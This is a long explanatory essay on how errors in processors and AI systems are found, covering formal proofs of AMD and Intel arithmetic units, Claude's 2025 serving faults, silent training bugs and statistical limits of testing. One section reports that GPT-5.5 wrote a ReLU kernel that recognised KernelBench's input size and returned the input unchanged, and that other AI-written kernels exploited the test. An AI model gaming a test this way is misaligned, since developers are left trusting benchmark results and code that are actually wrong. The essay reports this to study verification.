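Moore and colleagues proved a narrower claim than "the K5 divides correctly". They assumed that the adder, the multiplier and the rounding circuit worked as the model described. The rounding circuit is the most awkward of these because the same mathematical description of it appears on both sides of the theorem. The theorem states that the program, which rounds by that description, gives the same result as applying the description to the exact quotient. The two sides could therefore have agreed even if the description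 had been wrong. As a safeguard, the team proved some facts about the description, but not that it met the IEEE standard. The proof also excluded division involving infinities, signed zeros and undefined values, which AMD tested exhaustively.

They later had to revise the proof several times, each time to correct a mismatch between the real hardware units and their descriptions in the proof. None of these revisions had exposed a bug by publication. The machine could recheck the whole proof in about two hours, so they didn't have to start again after each revision.

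David Russinoff, who had moved from Computational Logic to AMD, next tried to prove the K5's square-root program correct, and this time he discovered a bug that testing had missed. His paper *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* describes the change AMD made to the microcode as a result.

Russinoff then moved from microcode to circuits. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* describes his work on the K7, which AMD sold as the Athlon. He worked from register-transfer descriptions, which represent a multiplier as many logical operations on strings of bits. The IEEE standard is about numbers, so he first had to develop a theory connecting bit strings to numbers. This work uncovered the K7's two flaws. AMD corrected the design and proved the new version correct before manufacturing the chip, according to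 *ACL2*, a 2010 post on lispmeister's blog that reports a talk by Moore.

### Intel's proofs, from a multiplier to most of the arithmetic

Multipliers are hard to check automatically because their decision diagrams grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. In *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier*, Kaivola and Narasimhan dealt with this by dividing the proof to match the stages of the circuit. The multiplier breaks one number into slices, multiplies the other number by each slice, and adds these partial products, just as 47 × 36 is 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6. They used an automatic model checker to confirm that the circuit formed each partial product correctly, and that it added them and rounded the result correctly. They then used a theorem prover for the step the model checker couldn't handle, proving that the partial products add up to the full product.

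The work took three person-months, not counting the time to build the libraries of facts about integers and rounding, which Intel already had. The automatic runs took about an hour in total. The proof excluded denormals, numbers too small for the normal format, because the processor relied on software to handle them.

Kaivola and Narasimhan found no new errors in the Pentium 4. They had started late in the project, after extensive testing and other formal work. But when Intel applied the same proof to later versions of the design, it quickly found rare cases that the engineers had got wrong.

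Intel's Itanium processors had no dividing circuit of this kind. They divided by running short sequences of multiply-and-add instructions, which programmers and compilers could copy into their own programs. Harrison verified many of these sequences in HOL Light, along with others for square roots. Most already had proofs on paper. While formalizing one of the key theorems behind them, he noticed that a weaker assumption was enough, which allowed Intel to design faster sequences.

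Harrison also proved limits on the error in computing functions such as the sine. Inputs very close to a multiple of π/2 are particularly difficult. When the program subtracts the multiple, nearly all the digits cancel, and a tiny rounding error can become a large part of what is left. The proof therefore has to establish how close a floating-point number can get to such a multiple, which is a problem in number theory.

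The largest effort was on the Core i7, which Intel launched in 2008. Kaivola and colleagues used proof as the main check on its execution cluster, the part of each core that does the computation for every microinstruction. The chip had more than 2,700 microinstructions, which are the elementary steps into which it breaks up a program. The proofs took about 20 person-years. Five to eight people worked on them at any time, a team similar in size to a normal testing team or slightly larger. They kept some early simulation but dropped the main kind of testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and generate random inputs until they have covered most of the list.

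The chip makers replaced tests with proofs, instead of adding proofs on top, partly for economic reasons. When a team tests thoroughly first, testing finds most of the bugs and is credited with finding them. The few that remain are in obscure cases, so a small amount of proof finds none of them, and even a large amount finds very few for the effort. Proving only some features correct does not save much testing either. Testers still need to work through their full list of situations, because they count on reaching others that nobody thought of along the way.

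Three of the cluster's bugs reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster in the design, and full-chip simulation caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced two of the five to logic that the team had not finished verifying in time, and the other three to incorrect specifications. In one of these three, the circuit and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier chip, and both lacked a change that the designers had intended. The circuit therefore met its specification but was still wrong, much as the Pentium's table had matched its own checksum. In another, the cluster exactly followed the agreed protocol with the memory system, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error report.

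The low count is good evidence that proof can replace most testing of a component like this one. It is weaker evidence that proof worked better than testing would have, because the execution cluster also had the clearest specifications and the most experienced verifiers of any part of the chip.

### Why arithmetic came first

Harrison gives several reasons why hardware, and arithmetic in particular, suited formal verification. The most important is probably the written IEEE standard, which defines almost completely what a division should return, and few people dispute that definition. O'Leary notes that designers record their intentions for other parts of a chip in English prose, tables, diagrams and fragments of code. The Core i7 team had this problem even inside the execution cluster, where the microinstructions that took the most effort to specify were internal ones that no public manual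 described.

Arithmetic circuits are also compact and fairly self-contained. They take in numbers and produce a result a few clock cycles later. Symbolic simulation handles such pipelines well and could verify most of the Core i7's microinstructions directly. Control logic was harder because its behavior depends on what the rest of the chip has been doing. To rule out interference, the team needed an invariant with about 800 parts, which people had to find.

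Mistakes were also expensive. Intel could not repair a divider already etched into silicon, and according to O'Leary, a 2003 analysis put the cost of a similar error at $12 billion, given how many processors the company was selling by then.

A less obvious reason is that arithmetic changes slowly. Division means the same thing in every generation of chips, so engineers can reuse the specification and much of the proof. Starting from nothing is slow. When Brock modelled a Motorola signal processor in ACL2, the model took 15 months and the general-purpose libraries another six, after which he could verify a program for the chip in about a month. O'Leary quotes a maxim that the effort of verifying matters less than the effort of verifying again. Many of Intel's current proofs are based on those for the Pentium 4.

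### What stayed unproved

The execution cluster was one of four clusters in a Core i7 core. The other three fetched and decoded instructions, scheduled them, and handled memory. Intel had used proof on selected features of such logic, but still checked it mainly by testing. The same was true of the microcode, which is about as complex as a cluster. A simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion, so a single simulator would need roughly 30 to 40 years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. All of Intel's simulation before manufacturing, run on a large server farm, covered no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time.

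Even complete proofs of this kind miss some flaws. McLellan describes the Spectre vulnerabilities, which had been present in modern processors for about 20 years before researchers found them. A processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early, which affects the timing of later operations in ways that can reveal secrets to an attacker. Such a chip can still do every division correctly, and a proof of this would not detect the flaw because the specification covers only the results that instructions return, not what their timing reveals.

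The use of formal proof has spread since the Core i7. By 2016 Intel was applying it to the arithmetic of virtually all its processors and graphics chips. It had specified more than 3,500 microinstructions and written over a million lines of specifications and scripts. AMD, IBM and Centaur used similar approaches. *Formal Specification and Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2* (Russinoff, 2019) describes work at Arm that models circuits in a restricted form of C++, which a program translates into ACL2. Intel has also applied formal verification beyond circuits. *Pioneering Software Formal Verification Methodology for Firmware* (Puri, Roychowdhury and Mandal, 2024) describes its use on the firmware that manages a processor's power and temperature, which is much less tidy than a divider.

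Chips still ship with errors. In 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw in RDSEED, an instruction on its Zen 5 processors that supplies random numbers for uses such as making encryption keys. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions could return 0 far too often while signalling success, so a program had no warning that the number was not random. The 64-bit version was unaffected. AMD issued microcode updates, which Intel could not do for the Pentium's table.

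RDSEED has no rule like "the exact quotient, correctly rounded" to define each correct result. A 16-bit random number should be 0 about once in 65,536 tries, so no single result is wrong, and the flaw shows only in how often 0 appears. Engineers can still specify part of the behaviour, for example that the instruction must not signal success unless the random-number generator has delivered a new value. That rule concerns the link between the generator and the rest of the chip. Such links are harder to specify than arithmetic because engineers must describe both sides correctly.

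## Finding where silent errors enter an AI system

An AI system has many more links of this kind than a processor, and engineers can change them from one day to the next. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. One of the faults, like the Pentium's, was in a single numerical operation.

### How Claude lost its most probable tokens

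Claude's sampler picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Thousands of absurd tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they would turn up often enough to spoil a long answer. Anthropic's sampler therefore uses a rule called top-p. It adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and excludes the remaining tokens.

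Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "a" 0.015, "located" 0.008, and all other tokens together 0.007. The running totals for the first three are 0.97, 0.985 and 0.993, so with a threshold of 0.99 the sampler chooses among those three. If "Paris" dropped off the list, "a" would come up about half the time instead of 1.5% of the time. The sentence might still continue sensibly ("a city on the Seine"), and nothing would crash.

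To apply the rule, the sampler needs the most probable tokens in order. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow because Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k, which returns roughly the k most probable tokens. Missing a few of the less probable ones hardly matters, since the sampler would rarely have picked them. But a defect in the TPU version of the XLA compiler sometimes made the operation miss the most probable token.

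Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) reports that a different problem had hidden the defect for months. Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. The TPU's vector processors work in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. By default, the XLA compiler may save time by keeping a number in 32 bits where the program specifies 16. This can cause errors when some operations use the 32-bit version of a number and others use the 16-bit version.

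In an invented example, two tokens have fp32 probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004 and the tokens tie. If one operation sets a cutoff at the fp32 maximum of 0.4012 and another compares the bf16 values with it, the most probable token is dropped because 0.4004 is below the cutoff.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that a token occasionally went missing at temperature zero, when the sampler should always take the most probable token. They added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a defect in approximate top-k that they did not know about.

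### Why it seemed random, and why evaluations missed it

Approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error was systematic because any TPU server running the same compiled program under the same conditions would produce it. But batch size varies with how busy a server is, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

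The error also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. This is probably because a compiler optimizes neighbouring operations together, so changing one can alter the instructions it produces for another.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not change the final answer, which is usually what a benchmark scores. Anthropic's privacy controls also gave engineers little access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

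The other two faults added to the confusion. From 5 August, routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Separately, a wrong setting on TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters.

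Anthropic removed the wrong setting from its servers on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. It undid the sampling change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same error, it undid the change for that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It published rates of 0.8% and 16% for misrouting but no comparable rate for the top-k error.

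As a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the sampling arithmetic to 32 bits, which reduced efficiency slightly. Exact top-k also has a much clearer specification: return the k largest values. "Approximately the k largest" leaves open which values the operation may miss, and a test that allows for some missing tokens may not detect that the most probable token is among them. Anthropic also began running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

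### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the causes, which were three changes to Claude Code and related products. The numerical layers were working normally this time.

Only one of the three was a programming error. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce, and they took over a week to find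 the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty change with access to the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

In the other two cases the software did what its engineers intended. On 4 March they lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. On 16 April they added an instruction to keep text between the model's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

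An engineer could write "delete the old reasoning once per idle period" as a precise rule and prove that the code follows it, but nobody can write a comparable rule for how a sentence of English instructions will affect how well a model programs. Proof would have helped with only the second of the three changes, even though users experienced all three as the same vague decline.

### Silent bugs in training software

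A training error can be even harder to notice than a serving error, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the finished model should be like. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from the public issue pages of software libraries. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%.

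These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody noticed, diagnosed and wrote up, so they do not measure how often a training run goes wrong. They may also understate the share of errors in layers that few people can debug. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on user code and libraries and paid little attention to compilers. In one compiler bug collected by Jiang and colleagues, if a developer ran a model once without updating its weights, the compiled program could keep skipping the updates, which could stop the model from learning altogether.

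Testing the network alone would miss most silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks a model before training starts, and applies it to two published collections containing 27 silent bugs. Of these, 21 were in places the tool could not inspect. In one case, the program shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so they no longer matched.

The best-known case comes from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. Its software split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small ones. These copies were supposed to stay identical. At every step, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight, and scales it down if it is too large. A bug in the DeepSpeed library applied this scaling to the small layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different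 updates and drifted apart.

The loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, looked normal throughout. BLOOM's developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model to measure its effect. When they merged the mismatched copies, the loss on test data was 2.7% higher after 2,000 steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000.

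"The copies stay identical" is an invariant, like the limit of 8/3 in the division proof. The team's tool, TrainCheck, looks for such rules automatically. It records runs of working training programs, keeps the rules that held throughout, works out when each rule applies, and then checks the rules while another program trains. It detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step, whereas existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan (2025). It also found six previously unknown bugs. But the rules are only known to have held in the recorded runs, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

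Released software still contains errors of this kind. *TTrace* (2025), which describes another checking tool, reports tests of many combinations of ways to split training across GPUs, using the latest stable versions of two Nvidia libraries. The tests found three new silent bugs, and Nvidia confirmed all of them.

### AI-written kernels that pass their tests

Language models now write GPU kernels, and developers often judge these kernels with KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems. It runs each kernel on random numbers between 0 and 1 and accepts it if its output is close enough to that of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks.

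Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, had seven models write five kernels for each problem. They tested the kernels on the usual inputs and then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the usual test and failed the extended one. Most of the 35 were single operations, the simplest problems in the set.

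One of these problems was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the test's dimensions, 4096 by 393,216. If so, it returned the input unchanged; otherwise, it ran a proper ReLU. Since the test contained no negative numbers, the answer was correct, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. A test could expose the error only by including negative numbers in an input of that exact size.

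Other failures look like honest mistakes. A kernel for a normalization layer calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but it can lose precision when the two terms are large and nearly equal. For 1000, 1001 and 1002, the true variance is 2/3. The mean of the squares is 1,002,001.67, which rounds to 1,002,002 at seven digits, and subtracting 1,002,001 leaves 1. Subtracting the mean from each number before squaring avoids the problem. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs, but it reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger and 0.089 when they were a hundred times smaller.

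The extended test is still a sample. Zhang and colleagues also had two language models read the source code of 453 kernels that passed it and ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed that four of them exploited the test.

Some KernelBench problems could hardly reveal an error. One problem was to compute the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of n numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a kernel could pass by returning this constant without using the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives this example and estimates that the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by 31% on single operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that the benchmark's developers have since repaired such problems, along with others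 whose correct outputs were smaller than the permitted error.

Estimates of how many accepted kernels are wrong vary widely. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports on 2,638 AI-written kernels that had been accepted as correct. Of these, 1,487, or 56%, passed KernelBench's original check but failed a stricter one. Rounding can't explain all of these failures, because 958 of the kernels failed a check that involves no numerical tolerance. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate for an AI system that repeatedly improves its own kernels. A program rechecks the fastest new kernels on unfamiliar sizes and extreme values, and 1.8% of those checked failed.

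Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from which kernels people tested and what they counted as a failure, so neither is a general error rate for AI-written kernels. But even 1.8% is high for code that may run billions of times, which helps explain why some researchers now want proofs that such kernels are correct.

### How often chips corrupt data

Meta puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 that sometimes produce wrong results. Bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays, which engineers have worked on for decades, are down to about one per million.

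Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six interruptions in a 54-day period to silent data corruption. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Ma and colleagues cite the six interruptions along with Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Those figures date from 2024. More recently, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reported 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have more than one incident a day.

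The newer rate is nearly twice the older one, but this does not show that chips have become worse. Meta counted interruptions it traced to corruption, while the newer count comes from a detector built to find such corruption. Both rates may be too low. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster and found that standard tests miss over 60% of such devices. Some had developed their faults with age, and many that passed general tests failed on particular training data.

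### What faulty chips do to a model

Training makes many small adjustments, so it might compensate for an occasional wrong number. Ma and colleagues tested this on their fifteen pairs of faulty and sound machines by varying how often they corrected the faulty one.

The researchers first replaced each faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each block of calculations, to keep errors from building up. The share of wrong values ranged from zero on some machines to about 2.9% on the worst, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Next, the researchers let errors build up for a whole training step before restoring the correct weights. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was only 5.1% of the gradient's size.

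Finally, they made no corrections. The loss stayed almost identical on both machines, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift about as fast as the others. The speed of the drift therefore seems to depend less on how many errors a chip makes than on how sensitive training is to any disturbance.

Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. The team also took an existing model, Mistral-7B, and trained it further on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the sound machine's, and the models' answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss rose sharply near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0% on a set of questions where the sound machine's model scored 90.8%. Similar spikes on other machines came earlier,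 and training recovered.

The experiment may understate how often such chips fail, because correcting the results so frequently kept the chips less busy. One machine that made errors at every step under light supervision made very few under close supervision. The compiler error in Claude also became harder to find when engineers looked more closely.

Altenbernd and Wiesner simulated faults instead, which let them choose what went wrong. They flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. Flipping a digit bit changes the number by less than a factor of two, which had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping a middle bit of the scale can multiply or divide the number by 256 or by 65,536, which raised the loss. Flipping higher bits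 often led to "not a number".

The timing of the fault also mattered. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Nearly all the measurable damage came from faults in the backward pass, because those errors go directly into the weights.

In runs of 10,000 steps, they introduced a fault about once every hundred steps and let it last for up to five.

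| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 |

These differences mean that the models with faults ended up where the others had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. This was a stress test, with faults far more frequent than in real clusters and aimed at the operations where they do the most harm. In a shorter experiment, one fault per thousand steps left the loss unchanged.

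Both studies used small set-ups, and large clusters may be more vulnerable. Engineers normally limit the size of the gradient to protect training from sudden jumps. If a fault makes the gradient infinitely large, this safeguard divides by infinity and sets every part of the gradient to zero. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that when thousands of GPUs combine their gradients, one faulty device could waste a training step for all of them, though they did not test this on a cluster.

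### How far each error spreads

A damaged chip used in training can affect every copy of the model, because its wrong calculations alter the weights, which the developer then copies to every server. Comparing two servers will then no longer reveal the fault. The same is true of bugs in training software.

| Layer | Cause | Which copies share the error | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product software | Claude Code deleted old reasoning at every turn | All sessions resumed after an hour's break, on affected versions | User complaints, then debugging |
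| Serving software | Routing sent requests to the wrong servers | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | User complaints, then debugging |
| Compiler | Approximate top-k dropped the most probable token | TPU servers running the same compiled program, at certain batch sizes | User complaints, then debugging |
| Training framework | DeepSpeed scaled some gradients on one GPU only | All runs with the same software and set-up, and every copy of the resulting model | By luck, while investigating another error |
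| GPU kernel | ReLU shortcut returned its input unchanged | Every GPU running the kernel, for negative numbers at one input size | Tests with the signs reversed |
| Chip | Manufacturing defect or wear | One device, but every copy of a model trained on it | Comparison with a sound machine |
| Weights | The model learned something wrong | Every copy of the model | Repeated and reworded questions |

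## Estimating an error rate too low to see in tests

Claude's sampler, BLOOM's training software and the Pentium's divider all passed many tests before anyone noticed they were faulty. A clean test record therefore does not show that a component never fails, but it does give an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of its inputs. One randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so the highest remaining value satisfies

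(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, the left side is almost exactly e<sup>−pn</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After a thousand tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 1,000. One failure among the n tests would raise this upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two to about 6.3/n.

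*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the exact version of this formula. Language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. At the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs followed the language's rules, and after rounds of correction all 604 did. Since 3/604 is about 0.5%, the method should fail on fewer than one in 200 descriptions of the same kind.

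The 95% confidence level means that a component with a failure rate above the limit would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular component's failure rate is below the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the component beforehand.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the Pentium, that number is 300 million at IBM's rate of one error in 100 million divisions, and 27 billion at Intel's rate of one in 9 billion. A single computer could run either number of tests, since Andreas Kaiser used one to calculate 25 billion reciprocals in a day.

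AI services handle far more requests than anyone tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of requests a day. For a service with one billion a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
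| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |
| 60 billion | 1 in 20 billion | 0.05 |

Three billion tests equal three days of the service's traffic. The servers could run that many, but someone or something also has to judge the answers. A person judging one answer a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years.

### What the tests must be like

The limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the tests. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. At Intel's rate, Kaiser should have found about three errors in his experiment, but he found 23, presumably because reciprocals are not typical divisions. For an AI service,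 the conditions that matter include more than the text of the request. Claude's top-k error appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a million tests on a quiet server might all have passed.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a team writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the team has effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3% rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous run has failed. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), later work with the same model found that even small departures from independence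 can change the result significantly.

Finally, the judge scoring the tests has to recognise wrong answers. If it misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests can limit the estimated rate of that kind. On some early KernelBench problems, a kernel that returned only zeros could have passed any number of tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as its chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, and makes the result conditional on a stated definition of failure and scoring method.

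### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing aircraft software would need. It assumes a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that only just met this requirement would run for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

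Littlewood and Strigini show why the requirement is so strict. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so each has to be about this reliable.

Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once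 in 5,000 years of running. In a military-style command and control system, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a tester may expect after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. For someone who began with no opinion about the software, they derive

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

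After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without failure, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the software had a 50% chance of running another billion without failure.

These arguments apply only partly to AI. The enormous test times arise because flight software has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which a tester could run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. An AI service can answer a billion requests in a day, so time is no longer the main obstacle. For a GPU kernel, a program can compare each result with a slower and more exact calculation, which makes billions of tests practical. For open-ended answers, it is still hard to judge each answer and to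 match the tests to real use.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that this moved the doubt to the test equipment and the program that checks the answers. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often attributed to them a limit of 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup> failures per use. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

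### Combining tests with other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. They may have proved part of it correct, or used the same methods on earlier products. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in the prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Engineers then adjust these probabilities as test results come in.

However, a strong prior needs strong evidence. If a company's methods have produced ten satisfactory systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, chance that the next will be satisfactory. They also found that someone can't expect a million hours without failure after only a thousand hours of testing unless they more or less believed it before the test.

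Assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid relying on beliefs they can't justify. They state only the probabilities they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

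Suppose its maker can justify 90% confidence, before any road tests, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. A simple, verified safety system that can stop the car might provide that confidence. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes a car slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because testers would find that one hardest to distinguish from an acceptable car. The odds in the car's favour begin at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Clean driving therefore has to reduce the weight of the bad case to 9/19 of its initial value, which takes 69 million miles. If the maker can justify only 10% confidence, the odds begin at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

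After a failure, the conservative method also requires more miles than an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. With one fatal accident, the ordinary calculation requires 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 accidents per billion miles, while the conservative method, with its 90% prior confidence, requires 3.88 billion.

Software updates also complicate the estimate. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the maker then changes the software. If the new version is certainly no worse, the old miles count in full. If the maker is only 99% sure of that, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed, because the 90% confidence in the design does not carry over to the new version. Anthropic made three harmful changes to Claude Code and related products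 within six weeks, so there is some reason to doubt that a new version is no worse in AI as well.

A different calculation starts from the chance that the software has no faults at all. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) call for certifiers to estimate this chance. If it is f, and faulty software fails on a fraction q of uses, then

probability of no failure in n uses = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

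The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Suppose f is 90% and the software has completed some number of uses without failure. Even with the least favourable value of q, it has a 97% chance of completing the same number again and a 93% chance of completing ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier formula, which assumes no prior opinion, gives 50% and 9%.

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type may make only about a thousand test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. But certifiers initially need confidence only in a small fleet for the first six months or so, and a clean record over that period then supports confidence in the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version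 of this idea for self-driving cars.

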